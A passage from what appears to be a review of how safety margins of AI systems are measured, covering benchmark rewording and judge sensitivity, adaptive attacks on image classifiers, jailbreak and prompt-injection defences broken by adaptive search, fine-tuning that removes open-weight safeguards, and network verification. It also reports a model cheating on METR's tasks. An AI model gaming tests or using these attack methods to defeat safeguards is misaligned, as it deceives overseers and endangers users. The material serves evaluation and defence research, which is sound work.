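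Other researchers found that rewording made little difference. In the rewording check for ManagerBench, the share of safe choices changed by less than 0.2 points for Qwen-3-8B, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4, but by about 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Li and colleagues ran a similar check on their prompts, which offer a choice between rescuing a person or animal at low risk and rescuing an object in danger. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote all 285 prompts, and two other models checked each new version for meaning, constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that failed either model's check on any point, which left 262. They gave each of these to four of the tested models, four times per model. The rate of choosing the person or animal went from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash, from 16.7%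 to 15.7% for Kimi K3 and from 78.6% to 73.0% for Jev 1.13. The 95% intervals for all four changes include zero, but Jev's runs from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10, so a large effect is still possible.

These results conflict less with the larger effects than they seem to, because both checks compared overall rates. A rate stays the same if ten requests become unsafe and ten others become safe. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4% of the requests were safe in the original form and unsafe in another, even though none of the four new forms had a higher rate of harmful replies than the original.

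The size of the change probably matters too. Simhi and colleagues reworded only the statement of the goal in a long scenario, a much smaller change than translating a whole request into Chinese. How often a model chose the safe option to begin with may also matter. Qwen did so about 7% of the time, GPT-5 about 89% and Claude about 96%, so they may have had few borderline cases that rewording could change. Gemini, at 56%, was nearest the middle and changed most, but this is only one model.

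Li and colleagues would have had difficulty counting changes prompt by prompt. When they asked the original question four times in the same words, the models that answer in free text switched between the two choices on 8% to 75% of the prompts, depending on the model. These models mostly ran at higher temperatures. With that much variation between identical prompts, comparing single replies to the old and new wordings would mostly measure random sampling.

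None of these studies varied the size of the change, the ambiguity of the request and the temperature separately, so the explanations remain plausible but untested. But arithmetic alone shows that the average rate can stay the same while results on individual requests change. Finding that rewording doesn't affect the average therefore can't support a claim that the model is safe on each request however a user words it.

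### Changing the judge while the replies stay the same

A tester can also change the measurement by having a different judge score the same replies. If two judges disagree about a reply, at least one of them is wrong or they define harm differently, but the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Rewording a request can change the reply itself, so a model that answers one wording safely and another unsafely really is unsafe on the second.

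Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply 12 times, with differently worded instructions each time. Half of the instructions told it to examine the reply claim by claim, and half told it to judge the reply as a whole. Half of each kind also gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings, and all 12 used the same definition of harm.

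| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The wording of the judge's instructions mattered more than the review method. DeepSeek V3's rate rose from 13.3% to 33.3% between two sets of instructions that both asked for a claim-by-claim review by an expert. One set called the judge an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the sets also differed in other words, so the change of title may not have caused the rise.

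The models' ranking was more stable than their harmful-response rates. DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe, but models with similar rates changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one set of instructions (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Claude was also judging its own replies in this comparison.

Most of the variation came from the 100 requests involving copyright. With all six models pooled, the rate for those requests differed by 39.6 points between the lowest and highest sets of instructions, while no other category differed by more than 5.4. It is often debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, so small differences in strictness can change many verdicts. The headline range of 24 points therefore shouldn't be applied to every safety test. The 370 requests in the rewording study,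 for instance, had no copyright category.

The smaller changes can still matter. For chemical and biological requests, the rate varied by 4.3 points around an average of 5.5%. That is about as large as the gap between the union and the worst form in the rewording study, which was between 3.3 and 5.4 points for four of the five models. A stricter judge would probably raise both the union and worst-form rates, so the gap might change less than either rate, but nobody has tested this.

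Zhang has no human labels for the disputed replies, so we don't know whether 13.3%, 37.5% or something in between is the best estimate for DeepSeek V3. Another comparison, with three judge models, produced even less agreement. The rates were highest when GLM-5 was the judge, but it was also given all the wordings that tended to make Claude strict, so either the model or the instructions could be the cause.

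The same problem affects classifiers that screen content automatically. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, used 15 wordings of a question to ask seven models whether inputs containing images were unsafe, and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer "unsafe". The standard deviation of this probability across wordings of the question for the same input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the data. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a score of 0.7 is only one standard deviation above a cut-off of 0.5. Inputs whose scores varied most were also more likely to be misclassified.

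Averaging the 15 scores usually gave better probabilities than the best single wording, but an average can't remove an error that all the wordings share. Weng and colleagues compared the averaged scores with a constant guess equal to the proportion of unsafe inputs in the development data. On a second dataset, the averaged scores beat this guess for only two of the seven models.

### What this does to a margin measured against a threshold

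Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives harmful replies to more than 20% of these 400 requests. If $T$ is the threshold and $x_c$ the rate measured under scoring choice $c$, the margin is

$$M_c = T - x_c.$$

DeepSeek V3 would pass by 6.7 points with the most lenient instructions and fail by 17.5 with the strictest. It would pass under three of the 12 sets of instructions, while GPT-4.1 would pass under all 12, by at least 14.8 points. A model can still pass after a change of judge if its margin is much larger than the range of plausible scores. Otherwise, its pass depends on a choice of judge that the published result may not mention.

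With 400 requests and a measured rate of 13.3%, random sampling gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 points on either side. Testing ten times as many requests would shrink this to about one point but wouldn't reduce the 24-point difference between the judges. Many published benchmarks don't account even for sampling error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

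A range across judges must also be treated differently from a range across wordings of a request. The failures under different wordings are all real, so a claim about every wording must count them all. The 12 rates for DeepSeek V3 are competing estimates of one quantity, and taking the highest would be cautious but could overstate the danger. Human labels on the disputed replies would help decide between them. Without such labels, a developer who tries several judges and reports the most favourable result can produce a safety margin just by choosing the judge's instructions.

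Using the same judge for the threshold and the measurement partly solves the problem. If a developer sets the limit at the rate of an older model that has proved acceptable, a strict judge raises both numbers. This works less well for models with similar rates, as the change of order between GLM-5 and Claude shows. It can also fail when the data change. Weng and colleagues set cut-offs that kept false alarms to 5% of safe inputs on one dataset, but the average rate exceeded 5% on the second.

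Sometimes the dispute is over what counts as success. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR called none of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, whereas counting cheating runs as successes had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only about 40%.

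When a model exploits a flaw in the test, counting the run as a success may overstate what the model can do, because it hasn't completed the task as intended. But counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have completed the task properly without the flaw. More runs of the same tasks would make the estimate under each rule more precise, but they wouldn't settle which rule to use.

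When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it considered. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be 8.7 hours below that level, and the same argument would apply. At 71 or 270 hours, the model would be far above that level, and a developer would need a different argument to claim any margin, though the longer horizon wouldn't prove the model dangerous.

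## Testing against an attacker who adapts

The rewording study sent every model the same five forms of each request, regardless of how the model replied. An attacker would read each refusal and use it to revise the next attempt. Testers can imitate this by searching the perturbation set for the lowest safety score, which is the true margin, though usually no one can tell whether the search has found it.

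### Projected gradient descent

The search is easiest to follow for image classifiers, where each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$. Brightness can change by any small amount, so the tester can compute a gradient, which lists how fast the score $h$ rises as each pixel gets brighter. The usual method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) set out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In terms of the safety score, it goes like this:

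1. Start from the original image or from a random image in the set.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current image.
3. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the score.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop at the first failure or after a fixed number of rounds.

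In symbols, one round is

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Proj}_C\bigl(x_k - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla h(x_k))\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the permitted region. Take an invented image with two pixels, both at 0.5, and the score

$$h(x) = 0.3 - 2(x_1 - 0.5) + 3(x_2 - 0.5).$$

Brightening the first pixel lowers the score and brightening the second raises it, so the search, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, brightens the first pixel and darkens the second.

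| Round | First pixel | Second pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The search could have stopped at the failure in round 2. Round 3 would have moved the two pixels to 0.62 and 0.38, so the projection brought both back to the limit.

The search tries only some of the permitted images, so the lowest score it finds, like any tested margin, is an upper bound on the true margin. The score in this example is linear, so repeatedly moving in the direction that lowers it always leads to the worst corner. A neural network's score can have many low points, and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

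The attack can also fail because of its step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a fixed step size doesn't guarantee reaching the minimum, even when there is only one low point. They also found that progress levels off after a few rounds, so an attack run for 1,000 rounds isn't necessarily strong. Their version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.

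A less obvious problem is the quantity the search minimises. Many testers use the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, instead of the slack. With two labels and a slack of 3, the wrong label has a probability of 4.7%. Multiplying all the classifier's scores by 100 doesn't change the label it picks for any image, but it raises the slack to 300 and lowers the wrong label's probability to about $10^{-130}$. The gradient of the logarithm is proportional to that probability, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the search stays where it started. Croce and Hein found a published classifier on which this happened for almost every pixel, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack work much better.

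They avoid the problem by dividing the slack by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)}.$$

When the first label is correct, scores of 5, 2 and −1 give a ratio of (5 − 2)/(5 − (−1)), or 3/6. Multiplying every score by 100 gives 300/600, so the ratio doesn't change. Across 43 classifiers, the best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% when it used the logarithm. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the ratio lowered it to 48.53%, so the choice of quantity to minimise mattered more than the choice of step sizes.

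### Obfuscated gradients

Suppose a defender rounds every brightness value to the nearest 0.1 before the classifier sees it. In the two-pixel example, a tiny change to either pixel now leaves the score unchanged. The gradient is zero, so the search never moves and the tester reports a margin of 0.3. But the image with pixels at 0.60 and 0.40 still scores −0.20, because rounding doesn't change those values.

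An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and put it back when computing the score. The search then takes the same steps as before. The score is still 0.30 after the first round, because 0.54 and 0.46 are both rounded to 0.5. It falls to −0.20 after the second, so the rounding had hidden the slope without removing the failure.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The gradient may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. It may be random because the defence alters each image randomly, or many layers of computation may make it too large or too small for the search to use. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on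 obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, using only perturbations that the original papers had allowed.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding brightness values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more typical images | 46% | 9% |
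| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The designers of the last defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues successfully attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over the random alterations.

*Adversarial training*, in the first row, runs a search such as PGD during training and teaches the classifier to label the resulting images correctly. Without the re-encoding, it was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy at the same $\epsilon$. Adding the re-encoding therefore made the classifier less robust, although the original test showed a large improvement. The re-encoding had weakened both the search used in training and the one used in testing.

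The re-encoded classifier's accuracy had fallen to 67% on images designed to fool a different classifier, but only to 80% under the attack aimed directly at it, which hinted at a problem. Athalye and colleagues listed several such warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) caution in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can obfuscate gradients without showing these signs.

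### Why adaptive tests still missed failures

Athalye and colleagues recommended testing every defence against an *adaptive attack*, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but often it was an unchanged copy of one that had broken an earlier defence. The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used only known tools. For most of the defences, accuracy fell to that of a comparable model without the defence. All but one of the groups behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

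The 13 defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all defences would fail. But they show that when a paper calls its tests "adaptive", that is weak evidence of how hard anyone tried to break the defence, and a team that has spent months building a defence may not be the best judge of when to stop attacking it.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with nothing for the tester to tune. It combines two versions of their improved PGD with another gradient-based attack and one that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and a version that needs slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

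Athalye and colleagues had advised taking the most successful attack for each image before averaging, which corresponds to the union in the rewording study.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack, their battery of attacks, as a minimum test. A defence that fails it needs no further study, but one that passes may still have failures that only a custom attack finds. AutoAttack is therefore compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' insistence that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The leaderboard RobustBench allows for such failures. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models and listed each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack result.

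Adversarial training has withstood attempts by many capable people to break it, and they published what they found. This is better evidence than any single test, but adversarial training has not solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in experiments, but says it is hard to apply to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and is ineffective against kinds of perturbation it wasn't trained on.

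### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two main threats. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get a harmful reply. In a *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that tests of defences against both had become worse than tests of image classifiers a decade earlier. Many papers reused a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack search with little compute.

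They selected 12 defences of four kinds:

- extra instructions in the prompt (three defences)
- training on examples of attacks (three)
- separate filters that screen text (four)
- hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about (two)

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated adaptive attacks raised the rate to about 90% or more for 10 of the 12 defences. The exceptions were a filter called PIGuard, at 71%, and a hidden check called Data Sentinel, at over 80%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand because one automated attacker had learned to score highly without defeating the defence.

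The fairest comparison of fixed and adaptive tests comes from 80 scenarios in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks. The fixed test used an attack text that comes with the benchmark, and the adaptive test used an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the attack success rates for two of the four models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
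|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

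On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed test gave a 0% attack success rate in every row, including the one with no defence. Someone who tested only a defended version would have credited the defence with a result the model achieves without it. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time in those same rows.

The table also shows exceptions to the headline result. No attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini exceeds 90%, and Spotlighting lowered the rate from 75% to 47%, a large difference for 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these rates, which is plausible but untested. They also note that the search varies a lot between runs, and they ran it only once per scenario. PIGuard was the best defense overall, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that blocks so much legitimate work can be expected to block some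 attacks too.

Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence and in 95% with it. Most of the attack's success came from trying attacks on the defended system and learning from the results.

People did even better in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, where more than 500 participants together beat every challenge without being told which defence, if any, they faced. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares many people with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A tester might therefore learn little more from hiring one expert than from running a program, but much more from letting many people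 try.

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested don't include systems in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injected instruction can't change such a plan, so the attack would fail. These systems suit fewer tasks, because an agent often must read something before it can decide what to do. But they prevent a whole class of failures by design, whereas the filters and extra instructions only made the failures harder to find.

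### Safeguards on weights that anyone can change

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the attacker can also retrain the model. Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method, TAR, as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks it considered. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise, using only the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed the safeguards could resist.

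TAR is supposed to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Researchers check this with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%. The original paper reported that two of its retraining attacks left the model near that level and a third raised its score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The original results fell within the range they saw, but each attack's best run exceeded 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. RepNoise also failed in some runs. Its original test ran with random shuffling of the training data switched off, so it could produce only one outcome.

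A single run is a poor guide because an attacker can repeat the attack. If each run has a 30% chance of success, one run will probably fail, but five runs have an 83% chance of at least one success.

Small changes to the training settings, or a different program for running the same training, also made the attacks more reliable. TAR's designers had tested 28 attacks and highlighted the average result. Twenty of the 28 were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two were of the most effective type, which the designers had themselves found could get past the safeguard. If two of 28 attacks always worked and the others never did, the average success rate would be 7%, but an attacker who chose either of those two would succeed every time.

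The format of the questions also mattered. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the questions in their standard format and over 45% when Qi and colleagues put them in the model's usual chat format. A later version no longer had this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions about biology. It also scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. This loss of general ability makes its low score on dangerous questions much less impressive.

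Retraining on unrelated harmless material also brought back much of the behaviour that the two safeguards were meant to remove. This is strong evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Like obfuscated gradients, the safeguards had mostly made the failures harder to find.

Later safeguards have had similar trouble. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that attacks needing few resources and no retraining raised success rates on recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model on their own computers have easier ways to change its behaviour. The perturbation set left out changes that the attacker would try first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns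 it. This aims to prevent the failure itself, but it has to withstand the same kind of testing.

### How strong an attacker to assume

The objection that these tests assume an attacker who hardly exists is partly right. Few users want to break a model, and those who do seldom have its weights, a research team and unlimited attempts. A company that focuses only on the worst case may neglect failures that ordinary users meet every day. Qi and colleagues distinguish whether an average user will remove a safeguard by accident from whether any attacker can remove it on purpose, and a safeguard that an attacker can remove may still survive ordinary use. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly examines whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access might still resist one who can only send inputs and see the results.

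Attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model give harmful instructions. A user who types ordinary prompts will almost certainly never meet it, but someone who finds it can use it every day and post it online. The failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how long an attacker would take to find it. Even a few attackers matter if a single success does enough damage.

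The two sides disagree more about which claim a developer should make than about the evidence. Random sampling can support the claim that ordinary users will rarely see a harmful reply. A developer who announces on that basis that nobody can get one is overstating the result.

Most security claims lie between these extremes. Qi and colleagues give the example of a burglar-resistant safe with a TL-15 rating, which means that it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating expresses the safety margin as how much effort from a skilled attacker the safe can withstand, without claiming that it is unbreakable.

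### Margins measured in effort

For a model, the corresponding margin is the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

$$E = \min\{\text{cost}(a) : a \text{ succeeds}\}.$$

The effort needed for a successful attack can be measured in queries, hours or money. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports an early automated jailbreaking method that needed an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a successful prompt. It is hard to claim a useful margin for models that can be defeated so cheaply.

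Counting the attempts an attacker needs can show the value of a defence that a worst-case test would count as a failure. In one of the competition's challenges, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro (with reasoning switched on) when it had no defence, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON protected it. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, MELON would raise the average number of attempts needed from nine to 250. An attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed even against MELON. But if the service blocked an account after 20 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be 90% without MELON and 8% with it.

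These figures are only illustrative, because participants differed in skill and learned as they went. In another challenge, on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded more often against the version with a filter (23.8% of submissions) than against the version without one (9.3%), so who took part and how hard they tried probably affected the rates considerably.

Like other tested margins, a measured effort is only an upper limit on $E$, because somebody may know an attack that takes less effort. If all the attacks failed, the test sets no upper limit on the margin, and it shows that the margin exceeds the effort spent only if the testers searched at least as well as a real attacker would. The Nasr study reports the median number of queries to the first success, which for GPT-5 Mini was 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. This median leaves out the scenarios in which the search failed after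 800 queries, so it understates the average effort required across all the scenarios.

Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second on one classifier and ten seconds on another, the second isn't more robust. Nasr and colleagues likewise give no credit for a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware, but they accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. The dispute is therefore over how much effort counts. Ten seconds is too little, but a defence may be good enough if breaking it would cost much more than the attacker stands to gain.

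The effort needed for an attack can also fall sharply. Attacking random resizing and padding was supposedly impossible, but an attack succeeded within months because somebody found a better way to compute the gradient. Once a successful attack is public, the next person only has to copy it. An effort margin should therefore include a date, a list of the tools and access that the testers had, and separate figures for the effort of finding an attack and of reusing it.

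The test also has to suit the way people will use the model. A developer that runs a chat service can limit attempts, watch for suspicious accounts and repair a weakness after the first successful attack. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like without being noticed, and later repairs don't change their copy.

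## Margins established by proof

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so ruling out every counterexample requires a proof. The usual method is to calculate a lower bound on the safety score across the whole perturbation set. If that bound is positive, the system is safe throughout the set.

### Interval bounds and branch-and-bound

Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. It computes

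$$a = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \operatorname{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h = 3.5 - a - b,$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. The system is safe as long as $h$ stays above zero.

*Interval bounds* track the range of each quantity through the network. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 2. The score is therefore at least $3.5 - 2 - 2 = -0.5$. The score may never get that low, so this bound doesn't show whether it can fall below zero.

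The bound is too pessimistic because it lets $a$ and $b$ both equal 2 at the same time, which is impossible, since $a = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ and $b = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. *Branch-and-bound* tightens the bound by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. If $x_2$ is between 0 and 1, then $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1, so $b$ is at most 1 and the score is at least $3.5 - 2 - 1 = 0.5$. If $x_2$ is between −1 and 0, the same argument works with $a$ and $b$ swapped. The two halves cover the whole region, so no input in it makes the system fail.

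The true margin is 1.5. When both ReLUs are active, $a + b = 2x_1$, which is at most 2, and when only one is active, it contributes at most 2. Narrower strips bring the proven bound closer to 1.5.

| Strips | Width of each | Proven lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 1.49 |

In this example the bound is always the true margin minus the width of a strip, so proving a small margin takes many strips. If the formula began with 2.01 instead of 3.5, the system would still be safe, but the true margin would be 0.01 and the proof would need more than 200 strips.

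A program that searches for such proofs is a *verifier*. It typically works as follows:

1. Bound the score over the region.
2. If the bound is positive, mark the region as safe.
3. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, for instance with projected gradient descent, and stop if the search finds one.
4. If it finds none, split the region and repeat the steps for each part.

The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or no answer if it runs out of time. It is *sound* if it never reports a false claim as proven.

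Splitting the inputs is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 brightness values would produce $2^{3072}$ regions. Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split on the ReLUs instead, with one branch where a ReLU's input is positive and another where it is negative. Once every ReLU's input has a known sign, the network is linear and its exact minimum is easy to compute. Here that takes at most four branches and gives a minimum of 1.5, but a network with 300 undecided ReLUs could need up to $2^{300}$ branches.

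Better bounds reduce the amount of splitting. *Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs, which interval bounds ignore. For any $z$ between −2 and 2, $\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $z/2 + 1$, the straight line through its two end points. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

$$a + b \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

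The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the score is at least 0.5 without any splitting.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven verifiers.

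The winner in both years was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound. In 2026 it solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that ran projected gradient descent and then tried to bound the score without splitting found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. (It also ran without a graphics processor, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference.)

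The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
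| Images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. Some of those claims allow a change to only one pixel, so the perturbation set is tiny.

Transformers, the kind of network behind chat models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and are about 100,000 times smaller than a chat model with eight billion parameters. The claims about them cover changes of at most 1/255 in each brightness value. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this problem set contains too few known failures to expose a faulty verifier reliably.

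Proof has clearly succeeded for the collision-avoidance networks, which advise pilots which way to turn based on five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Some proofs about these networks originally took days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The perturbation sets also have a physical meaning, which is much harder to achieve for pixels or words.

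A missing proof isn't evidence of a failure. One competitor trained image classifiers to make proofs easier, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images, allowing each brightness value to change by up to 2/255.

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

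We don't know whether the standard network or the wider one is more robust. The standard network's true score could be anything from 66.0% to 72.6%, and the wider network's could be anything from 60.3% to 74.6%. The standard network scores higher if we count only proofs. But whether a proof succeeds can depend on how the network is written, as another set of problems in the competition shows. Those problems come from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify.

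### When the running program differs from the proof

Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a program computes a safety score as

$$100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

The exact answer is 1, so a proof that the score is positive would be correct. In the common 32-bit format, however, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000 and returns 0, which counts as a failure. A computer that did the subtraction first would return 1. The same input can therefore be a counterexample for one program but not for another with identical weights.

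Real networks rarely mix such different magnitudes, so the errors are usually very small, but they matter when the margin is also small. Earlier competitions allowed for these errors by accepting counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. If a claim covers changes of up to 0.1 and the nearest failure is at 0.10005, one tool could correctly prove the claim while another submits that failure, and the judges might have to accept both answers.

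Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The judges run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise a competing proof.

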